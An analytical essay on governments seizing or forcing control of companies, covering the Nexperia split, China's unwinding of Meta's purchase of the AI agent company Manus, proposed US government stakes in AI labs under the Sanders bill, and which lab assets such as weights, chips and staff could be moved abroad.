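In October 2025 Nexperia's Chinese division announced on WeChat that its employees could disregard instructions from Dutch headquarters, according to Bits&Chips' *Nexperia China declares independence from Dutch HQ*. The division described itself as a domestic company. Nexperia still owned the Chinese subsidiaries, but ownership gave it little control over employees who no longer followed its instructions.

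Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (November 2025) describes how local managers gained control of the subsidiaries by taking their corporate seals, opening new bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. In China a company's seal serves much like a signature, so whoever holds it can make contracts in the company's name. Nexperia also accused the managers of refusing to pay for wafers and of sending false information to customers and suppliers.

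The Chinese side blames headquarters for the break. It says the Dutch managers stopped sending wafers to the assembly plant in Dongguan on 26 October and owed the plant more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), according to SemiMedia's *Nexperia Netherlands owes over $140 million to ATGD, China unit says* (2025). It has also complained that headquarters blocked its access to computer systems. Nexperia replied that it had supplied wafers throughout October and that the Chinese plants should have had enough stock for several months. The court has not decided who owed whom, but it dates the break to the period after it suspended Zhang.

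For a time the two halves still depended on each other, even though their managers were not cooperating. Several carmakers reportedly bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipped them to the Chinese plants themselves (Automotive Logistics, *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*). To replace the Chinese plants, Nexperia added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. The Chinese division looked for new wafer suppliers, and in August 2026 its top executive said it had reached mass production with 12-inch wafers less than eleven months after the cutoff. That claim comes from Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state-owned China Daily, which is unlikely to stress any problems with the new wafers.

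### Conflicting court orders

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three executives in Dongguan. It demanded 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the restoration of its control over Nexperia, arguing that the defendants had carried out discriminatory Dutch restrictions. In late August, before any trial, the court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business, about a quarter of the claim. Wingtech disclosed the freeze on 31 August. AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) reports that the freeze covers stakes in Chinese subsidiaries and lasts until August 2029.

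Nexperia answered that the frozen subsidiaries had been outside its control since October 2025 and played no part in its operations. The freeze therefore did little immediate harm to the business. But it made Nexperia's shares in those subsidiaries harder to sell, and selling them was one of the few ownership rights the company could still have used.

On 2 November the Dongguan court issued another order, which Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling intellectual property or assets. Later that month, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese subsidiaries in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech dismissed the claims as unilateral assertions, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)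 reports that Nexperia also won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the European Union.

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop using the Chinese case against the Chamber's measures. Wingtech had asked the Dongguan court to have the Dutch investigation called off or else to award it all the shares in Nexperia free of charge. The Chamber gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw both demands. It also barred the company from enforcing the order of 2 November and from obstructing Nexperia's licensing, financing and partnerships. By Wingtech's account, reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), most violations carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to a total of €300 million.

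Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The fines may still threaten the company, because its most valuable foreign asset, its holding in Nexperia, is in the Netherlands. ConocoPhillips similarly collected from Venezuela's state oil company by going after its assets abroad.

The November ruling also lets the court-appointed officials look for new investors in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials had already proposed a "Two Circles" plan, under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies but hold only a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech calls this expropriation. The officials deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech or are currently preparing to sell a majority stake. They argue that handing control back to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several major countries.

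The court can reasonably argue that it has not expropriated anything so far. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owns the shares, and the transfer to the administrator is temporary. But Wingtech has been without its voting rights for more than a year. If the court allowed a sale of control against Wingtech's wishes, that would be hard to distinguish from expropriation with compensation, even if the buyers were private.

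### Did the intervention save the assets?

Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts effective 1 October 2025, the day after the Dutch order. It booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). More than a third of that was goodwill, the amount a buyer paid for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. The losses also include $308.3 million for the deconsolidation itself.

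The rest of the company has recovered somewhat. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, up 9.3 percent on the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is still about 25 percent below the quarterly average for 2025, when the accounts included the Chinese subsidiaries for nine months. Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value that year by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

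The intervention almost certainly hastened the loss of the Chinese factories. They were part of a functioning corporate group in September 2025 and were refusing its orders within weeks. The intervention also weakened the mutual dependence that Karremans had wanted to preserve, because each side now had an urgent reason to replace the other.

Whether the intervention saved the European factories depends on what Zhang would have done next. If he meant to close them, the Netherlands kept the wafer business and lost plants in China that it could not have held anyway. If he had only studied a sale and dropped it, as his lawyer says, the country took heavy losses to prevent something that might not have happened. The court's concerns about European managers and the wafer orders make the government's version more plausible, but they don't prove that he planned to empty the factories. Even an order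 that keeps machines in Hamburg cannot recover designs that someone has already copied.

The court's measures probably had more effect, good and bad, than the minister's order. The order was the only protection for one day, until the court suspended Zhang. When Karremans lifted the order, he cited the court's measures as a reason for confidence. The Chinese division did not return to Dutch control. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Volt party asked whether the law would have been enough without the court and whether Karremans had foreseen China's reaction. Volt accepted that the government had needed to intervene but criticized how it did so.

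In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). The longer the split lasts, the less either side would gain from reuniting, because Nexperia is building up packaging capacity elsewhere and the Chinese factories are finding their own wafers.

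## Manus: an AI company leaves China, 2025 to 2026

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing websites and writing reports with little supervision. Its Chinese founders moved the business to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and sold it to the American company Meta that December for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale. By September Manus was independent again, and its largest shareholder was reportedly the Chinese company Tencent. Manus came as close as any other AI company has to moving out of its government's reach, though it probably didn't leave because it feared seizure. It had finished moving months before China objected, whereas the Dutch government tried to stop a transfer at Nexperia that it thought was still under way.

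### What moved and what stayed

The chief executive, Xiao Hong, had been starting companies in China since about 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was founded in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by Chambers. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. The founders therefore already had a foreign company about two years before they moved, and well before they released Manus in March 2025.

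Accounts of what happened to the staff differ. The Chambers analysis cites press reports that most employees in China moved to Singapore, while ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) describes layoffs. BestHub's *Why AI Startup Manus Abandoned China*, a weaker source, reports that the company disbanded its whole local team and blocked Chinese visitors from its website. Manus probably moved its core engineers and dismissed many of the rest. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

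The code presumably went with the engineers, since they kept developing the product from abroad. Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that user data was stored in the United States and Singapore.

Manus could not cut all its ties to China. Xiao still owned 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025. Its engineers had done the first work in China, and no later transfer could change that. The founders also remained Chinese nationals, so China could put pressure on them whenever they went home, or through any family or property they had there.

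### Reasons to leave

The timing of Manus's move suggests that its founders were thinking more about Washington than Beijing. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. An American rule in force since that January restricts investment in some kinds of Chinese AI (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). In May Senator John Cornyn publicly attacked Benchmark for investing (Fortune 2025). By July Manus had moved to Singapore, where Americans could fund it, and later buy it, with less legal and political trouble at home.

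Manus also depended on foreign suppliers. It built its agent on Western large language models rather than training its own, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). The leading American developers restrict access to their models from China, so a company that stayed there risked losing the models its product ran on.

Little evidence suggests that the founders expected China to seize the company. The company had promised a Chinese version of Manus on its website, which suggests that they once planned to do business there. So the move was not asset flight in the strict sense. But they may well have wanted to avoid Chinese control over a future sale, since a foreign purchase of the Beijing company would clearly have fallen under China's investment rules. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the move looked to the authorities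 like an attempt to evade regulation. An owner who expects a government to block a sale has much the same reason to move as one who expects a seizure, though less to lose.

When Meta announced the purchase, it tried to reassure American politicians by promising that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune (2025). This gave Beijing more reason to object, because China would keep nothing of a company that had started there.

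### The order of April 2026

On 8 January 2026, ten days after the deal was announced, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the sale complied with laws on export control, technology transfer, data, outbound investment and mergers. The order that followed on 27 April had a different legal basis. It came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, part of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency.

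The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, as the law firm O'Melveny points out. It prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) adds that the order did not name Meta.

Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, the Chambers analysis reconstructs how Chinese law could still apply. China's foreign investment law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly". Under rules in force since 2021, the security office reviews deals that give a foreign investor control of a business in certain sectors, including key technologies and important internet services. If the Manus project includes the development work in Beijing, buying the Singapore company is an indirect purchase of a Chinese business. The office can prohibit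 such a deal or, if it has already closed, make the parties undo it, and they cannot appeal.

The weakest part of this reasoning is its reading of the word "in". By the company's count, it had no employees in China when Meta bought it. The argument therefore depends on the project's history and on much the same team still making the same product. The Chambers analysis is sympathetic to the decision but concedes that it is hard to say in advance how much connection to China is enough.

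By using the security review, the government avoided having to prove that Manus had exported anything illegally. Zhou puts export control first among the government's likely concerns, but Manus's product was built on Western models and sold abroad, so it probably falls outside the most relevant entry in China's list of controlled technologies. According to the Chambers analysis, that entry covers AI interaction tools only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages.

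### The executives' travel

A Chinese order is not automatically enforceable in Singapore or the United States, so China needed another way to pressure the parties. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being. Both must have returned to China after the company moved.

Press accounts disagree about how formal this restriction was. A headline collected in the OECD's *China Intervenes in Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) refers to "exit bans". The Journal's report about a week later described guidance rather than a formal ban, according to the Chambers analysis. On 2 April the Ministry of Commerce said it was not aware of the matter. Guidance may work almost as well as a ban, because anyone who ignores it invites a formal ban and there is no written decision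 to challenge.

Pressure on two people matters far more at a company like Manus than at a mine. Manus had about a hundred employees and no large language model of its own, so much of what Meta bought was the knowledge of the founders and their engineers. China could not seize the servers in Singapore, but it could make it hard for Meta to use the people who knew how to improve the product. France could likewise put pressure on Pierre Moussa, the Paribas chairman, who had to stand trial at home after the bank's Swiss shares had gone.

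It is unclear how much the travel guidance influenced the outcome. Meta earns money from Chinese companies that advertise abroad, so it had its own reasons not to defy Beijing. The executives may also have wanted to keep working with Chinese investors.

### Undoing the sale

In early June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped Meta employees from using Manus for internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a memo telling employees to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems. At the time, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

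By then, Meta had owned Manus for five months and had started building its technology into the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta could give back the shares, but its engineers would still remember what they had learned. If China mainly wanted to keep the technology from an American rival, the order probably came too late to do so completely.

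On 11 August Manus told its users about the separation and said it would delete the data that some of them had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired the company. These users lost access on 23 and 24 August but could make a backup beforehand and restore it from 25 August. Some also had their subscriptions cancelled and received refunds, according to Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage*.

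Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" but did not name the jurisdictions. Users could put the same data back two days later, so the deletion was probably meant to clear records collected under Meta's ownership, not to keep the information from Manus. On 1 September Manus announced that it was formally independent and that its founders would continue to lead it.

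### Who owns Manus now

Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that three of the company's early Chinese investors, Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, helped buy it back from Meta for $2 billion. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part, and Tencent took its place by acquiring its former stake. Caixin's account of the ownership comes from one unnamed person close to Manus, but earlier reports of the negotiations agree with most of it.

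The company once belonged to a mix of American and Chinese investors and now belongs mainly to Chinese ones. Benchmark did not get its shares back, which a strict return to the earlier ownership would have required. In October the company raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026).

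The press has reported the following values for the company. Neither Manus nor Meta has confirmed the first three, and Manus did not disclose a valuation in October.

| Date | Event | Reported value | Yearly revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Benchmark's investment | $500 million | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Sale to Meta | $2–2.5 billion | $100 million |
| August 2026 | Buyback from Meta | $2 billion | $400–500 million |
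| October 2026 | New investment | $4 billion | Not reported |

The 2026 revenue figure comes from a July Financial Times report relayed by 毕 (2026), *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus*. The October value comes from Deutscher (2026), *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*.

Meta had paid at least twenty times Manus's yearly revenue and sold the company at four or five times. The buyers had good reason to bid low, since one of the Financial Times' sources doubted that Manus could keep growing without Meta. But if the $4 billion valuation in October includes the new money, investors valued the existing business at just under $3.5 billion, almost $1.5 billion more than Meta had received two months earlier. Meta had to sell, and only buyers acceptable to Beijing could realistically bid.

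The forced sale differed from an ordinary expropriation because the Chinese state did not take the shares for itself, and Meta reportedly got back roughly what it had paid. But Meta had not wanted to sell, and it lost the business's gain in value, most of which went to the investors who bought the company back. Esberg and Perlman count forced sales among the quiet methods of confiscation.

Benchmark seems to have roughly quadrupled its money in about eight months, provided that no later investors diluted its stake. It invested when the company was worth about $500 million and sold when it was worth at least $2 billion. None of the reports mentions Benchmark returning any of the money. The move to Singapore therefore paid off for an owner who took cash and left before the order, while the buyer bore the loss. Future buyers of relocated Chinese companies are likely to offer less, or to insist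 on Chinese approval before they pay.

The company's legal home is less settled than its ownership. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). A month later the Financial Times reported that Manus would stay in Singapore and operate independently of Tencent, but would have to restructure before listing its shares in Hong Kong. Manus's September announcement did not mention a move back to China.

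### Limits on other AI companies

The Manus order changed what Chinese AI companies expect more than it changed the law. The security review rules had been in force since 2021, but Zhou thinks the order was probably the first publicly reported case of China using the rules to block a foreign takeover in AI. In April, before issuing the order, the planning agency said it would look much more closely at foreign investment in Chinese AI companies, especially American purchases of technology developed in China.

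Many Chinese companies have put their Chinese business under a parent company in a place like the Cayman Islands and then listed the parent in Hong Kong, an arrangement known as a red-chip structure. The law firm Withers reports that China's securities regulator has also been tightening its treatment of these structures. This began at about the same time as the Manus order, though not necessarily in response to it. Together, the two measures make it harder for a founder with an offshore company to sell it to a foreign buyer or to list it.

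The position of employees is less clear. The travel guidance concerned two executives in one deal and came before the order. The Chambers analysis nevertheless describes a shift from regulating transactions towards regulating people. No published rule states whether engineers at other AI companies may leave, so cautious engineers will avoid trips home once they have moved abroad, or will not move at all.

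The order makes leaving less valuable for companies already built in China, because a foreign buyer must now allow for the chance that Beijing will cancel the purchase. But it may encourage new founders who hope to sell to an American company to go abroad before writing any code, since China's claim on Manus rested largely on work done in Beijing before the company moved. China would then lose such companies before its officials could tell which ones were worth keeping.

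## Proposals to take stakes in American AI companies

The Chinese government undid the sale of Manus with a one-sentence order. The American government has done nothing so abrupt to American AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, no American law requires a lab to hand over shares. The measures that move toward such a requirement, or that give the government other power over the labs, vary considerably in legal force.

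| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about federal stakes | No published terms | Probably a minority stake, by agreement |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Before Congress, not passed | Half of each large AI company, without payment |
| White House accord on AI safety | Signed, voluntary | None |
| Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic | In force under one of two laws | None, but Anthropic loses business |

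### Talk of a stake

The talks became public on 4 June 2026, when the news outlet NOTUS reported that officials were considering stakes in leading AI companies. President Trump confirmed the report the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, links Trump's interest to growing hostility towards AI among his voters.

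In July OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5 percent stake for the government (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, that stake would be worth $70 billion. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

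President Trump made his latest remarks in an interview with TIME on 28 September, which Stan (2026) describes in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He ruled out nationalizing the labs. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

That is weak evidence of a plan, but the Trump administration has taken stakes in many other companies. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts 29 deals involving direct ownership since January 2025, worth $26.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists some of them, including $8.9 billion for shares in Intel and $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum computing companies.

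The same list includes two arrangements in which the government paid nothing. In exchange for approving a Japanese company's purchase of U.S. Steel, the government received a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions. Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in exchange for permission to export chips. An AI lab could face a similar demand when it needs a permit or a contract, and the result would look like a voluntary deal, as with the quiet methods of confiscation that Esberg and Perlman describe.

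### The accord and the Pentagon's label

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of checks on themselves, including outside evaluations and independent board-level oversight. In December Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. The accord gives the government no shares or votes, and it mentions future laws or regulations too vaguely for a lab to plan around.

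Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The courts have split over the designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation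 and accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's petition describes the ruling as giving the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

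Anthropic keeps its shares and models despite the label. But if the September ruling stands, a lab that sells to the military risks losing that business when it refuses the government's terms. This strengthens the government's bargaining position without a new law, and a president could use that position to press for a stake in the lab.

### What the Sanders bill would take

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a much more drastic measure, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would impose a tax that companies pay in their own shares. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) attributes the idea to the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

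The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. These include receipts from selling models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, and advanced robots. A company could not get under the threshold by splitting itself up, because the bill adds together the receipts of businesses under common control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies this might cover first among the bill's practical problems.

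Each company would issue the government enough new shares to give it 50 percent of every share class, including any founders' shares with extra votes. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The existing owners would then own half the company and would receive no compensation.

A company might try to reduce its tax by first buying back some of its own shares, say 20 million of 100 million. Under the bill, repurchases do not reduce the number of shares used to calculate the tax, so the company would still have to issue 100 million shares. The bill doesn't specify how far back this rule applies. A company that underpaid would owe a penalty based on a 60 percent stake.

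| What the company does | Shares left with private owners | New shares for the government | Government's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full | 100 million | 100 million | 50% |
| Buys back 20 million, then pays | 80 million | 100 million | 55.6% |
| Pays nothing, then owes the penalty | 100 million | 150 million | 60% |

The buyback result is hard to reconcile with another clause, which says the government should hold 50 percent after the tax. The penalty clause also has a drafting problem. Read literally, it adds the penalty to the unpaid tax, which would give the government more than 60 percent. Either way, a company that resisted would risk giving the government a majority stake instead of half.

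The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. By then, companies would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, and the government would take shares only in the AI part. For a company such as Google, which uses AI in many of its products, deciding what belongs in each part would be a lot of work to finish in 90 days. It would also give managers a chance to put valuable assets in the untaxed part.

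A seven-member commission would hold the shares and elect as many directors as its voting power allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so conflicted with the other shareholders' financial interests. The bill would not merge the labs, and it would forbid the commission from using its votes in rival companies to coordinate how they compete.

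### The anti-inversion rule

American tax law limits what a company can gain by moving its legal home abroad, known as an inversion. If a foreign company takes over an American one and the American company's former shareholders end up with at least 80 percent of the foreign one, the tax code generally treats the foreign company as American. The Sanders bill keeps this rule and adds two stricter tests for AI companies. A lab that moved abroad would remain liable under either test.

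- Its former shareholders hold more than 50 percent of the new company, by votes or by value.
- Its managers still run it mainly from the United States, and at least 25 percent of the group's staff, pay, assets or income is there.

Suppose a San Francisco lab sets up an Irish parent company, and its shareholders swap each old share for one in the parent, while its staff stay where they are. The lab would owe the tax because the same shareholders would still own 100 percent of the parent. It would count as American even under the existing 80 percent rule.

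A second lab merges with a larger Canadian company, and its former shareholders receive 40 percent of the combined business. That is less than half, so the first test doesn't apply. But the executives stay in San Francisco, along with 30 percent of the group's staff. The lab would still owe the tax because any one of the four measures is enough, even if only a tenth of the group's assets and income were American. If the executives moved to Toronto and ran the group from there, the lab would not owe the tax, though thousands of its engineers might remain in California.

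Merging with a foreign company is hard for the largest labs. A lab's shareholders would end up with less than half of the combined company only if the partner were worth more than the lab, and few foreign companies are worth more than a trillion dollars. The owners would also give up majority control to avoid a tax that takes half their shares, although the merger, unlike the tax, would give them shares of equal value in exchange.

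The bill exempts a company with substantial business in its new home country, as defined by Treasury regulations in force on 18 January 2017. Those regulations require at least 25 percent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in that country. The company must meet all four measures to qualify, whereas meeting just one in the United States is enough to keep it liable under the second test. The exception applies to both tests, so the lab with the Irish parent could keep all its old shareholders and its San Francisco headquarters, and owe nothing, if it moved a quarter of its real business to Ireland. Under the bill, the Treasury could raise the 25 percent threshold but not lower it.

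The text is less clear about companies that were never American. It applies the tax to "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI revenue and does not specify that the company must be American. But a court would probably read the tax as limited to American companies and those the code treats as American, because an anti-inversion rule would have little purpose if foreign companies owed the tax anyway.

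The tax would also be hard to enforce abroad. The bill overrides any limit in a company's charter on issuing new shares, but Irish law governs how an Irish company issues shares, and an Irish court might not enforce an American tax. If it refused, the US government would have to rely on what it could reach at home, such as the lab's data centres and its payments from American customers.

### Gaps in the bill

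The bill covers a company's shares, so it does little to control property that people can copy, such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The anti-inversion rule applies when a foreign company acquires "substantially all" of an American lab's property. It might not apply if a lab sold a foreign company a copy of its weights, because the lab would keep the original. Other laws, including export controls and the directors' duties to shareholders, might still prevent the sale.

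The bill also does not stop employees from leaving. It may even encourage them to, because a lab would have to issue the government a matching share for each new share it issued as pay, including pay promised before the law passed. A lab would have to issue 2,000 shares to give an engineer 1,000. A start-up could offer shares without matching them until it passed $200 million in revenue.

The same rule would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, so the government and the private owners each hold $50 billion. The lab then raises $10 billion from new investors, which makes it worth $110 billion. The government must still hold half, or $55 billion, and the new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they put in. That leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, a loss of $5 billion. They would break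 even only if the lab turned the $10 billion into something worth $20 billion.

On these figures, raising the $30 billion that OpenAI was seeking in September would cost its existing private owners $15 billion. Labs would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, because the tax would not apply to loans, or to raise as much as they could before the tax began. Some would invest less. Spending from a lab's own earnings would not carry this extra cost, because the government would bear half the expense and receive half the return.

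A lab could also pay out cash before the tax date. The bill has a rule for share buybacks but none for dividends. If a lab worth $100 billion, including $10 billion in cash, paid that cash to its shareholders, the government would receive half of the remaining $90 billion. The shareholders would have $55 billion instead of $50 billion. Few labs have much spare cash, though, because they spend heavily on computing.

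Unlike the British laws that covered transfers made before nationalization, the bill does not expressly cover transfers made before enactment. It does not specify whether its anti-inversion tests apply to a takeover completed earlier, so a court would have to decide. Owners who moved early but kept 80 percent or more would usually gain nothing, because of the existing rule. The uncertainty mostly concerns mergers that leave the owners with more than half but less than 80 percent.

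### Whether the tax is constitutional

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality if it becomes law, but it does not assess whether they would win. They could challenge it on at least two grounds.

The first objection is that the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. Supporters answer that taking the shares would be a tax, and that governments can collect taxes in kind. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the Court regarded as ordinary articles of commerce. The precedent supports the form of payment but gives less support for the size of the tax or for taking shares with votes, since the oyster shells gave Maryland no control over the oyster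 business.

The companies could bring a second challenge under the constitutional rule that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which is impractical for a tax on companies concentrated in a few states. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, which would avoid the rule, but the companies could argue that a tax measured by half of everything they own is a tax on property. Maryland did not face this problem because the rule binds only the federal government.

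Courts may also ask whether a supposed tax resembles a penalty for unlawful conduct, as Ball (2024) explains in *The Federal Taxing Power*. The bill's opening findings say that a few "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and others. A company's lawyers could quote that language as evidence that Congress meant the tax as a punishment. If a court required compensation, the government would have to buy the shares at roughly their market value, and the bill would no longer raise money.

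### Arguments for and against

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the collective work of humanity, so the public should own part of what they produced and be able to slow it down. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5 percent annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $1.7 trillion at the valuations of roughly $1.4 trillion and $2 trillion discussed in September, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from outside the best-known labs.

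Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a more practical case. A company can report no profit to the tax authorities while telling its shareholders how well it is doing. A government that owns shares gains whenever the other shareholders do. If AI reduced employment, and therefore revenue from taxes on wages, a tax paid in shares would still bring in wealth from AI. An act of Congress would also be more open to public scrutiny than deals like the one with Intel.

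OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed a milder version, without offering to give up half their shares uncompensated. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI.

Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar who favours more public control of AI, doubts that the shares would produce much money. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell its shares or force the companies to pay them. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to cover that from dividends alone, because private shareholders would receive half. He would prefer a golden share, which gives the government control over important decisions without depending on dividends.

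He also warns that voters might blame the government for harm caused by companies it partly owned. Two former officials raised a related objection to the Intel deal, that policymakers might act as shareholders when they should act for the country. A government that depended partly on the value of AI companies would have a reason to be lenient with them. The commission's duty to promote public safety is meant to counter this, but its members would also be responsible for a fund from which voters expected yearly payments.

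The claim that companies would move abroad has some force, and the bill's sponsors evidently took it seriously. The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says the anti-inversion rule is meant to stop companies from moving offshore to avoid the tax. For existing labs, the rule and the cost of moving would both be substantial obstacles. The Congressional Research Service reports a projection of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States in 2026, out of more than $1 trillion worldwide. Much of it pays for data centres, which can't be moved abroad.

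The claim is stronger for companies that do not exist yet. Founders who incorporate in Canada or Britain from the start have no American company to invert, so the rule would not apply to them even if they later hired engineers from American labs. They would still need investors, chips and electricity, which are unusually abundant in the United States. But growing abroad would let them keep the half of their company that they would lose in the United States once its AI receipts passed $200 million.

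## What AI labs could move, copy or run down

The Sanders bill would take half of each large AI company's shares but leave the labs separate and under their own managers. Under forced consolidation, the government would go further and merge private labs, some against their will, into one supervised body, which would need their models, chips and staff as well as their shares. No American law provides for such a merger, but a lab that thought one likely could still prepare for it. Some of its property is much easier to put beyond the government's reach than a copper mine.

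### What a lab owns

The entries on loss of value are rough judgements, since few labs publish figures.

| Asset | Can it leave the country? | Can a copy leave while the original stays? | How fast does it lose value? | Who else has a hold on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, within hours | Yes | Within months | Cloud companies that store them |
| Chips and data centres | Chips can, buildings can't | No | Over several years | Cloud companies that own them |
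| Staff and know-how | Yes, if they are willing | Partly, by teaching others | Within a year or two away from the work | The staff |
| Code and data | Yes, within days | Yes | Code quickly, some data slowly | Customers, copyright holders |
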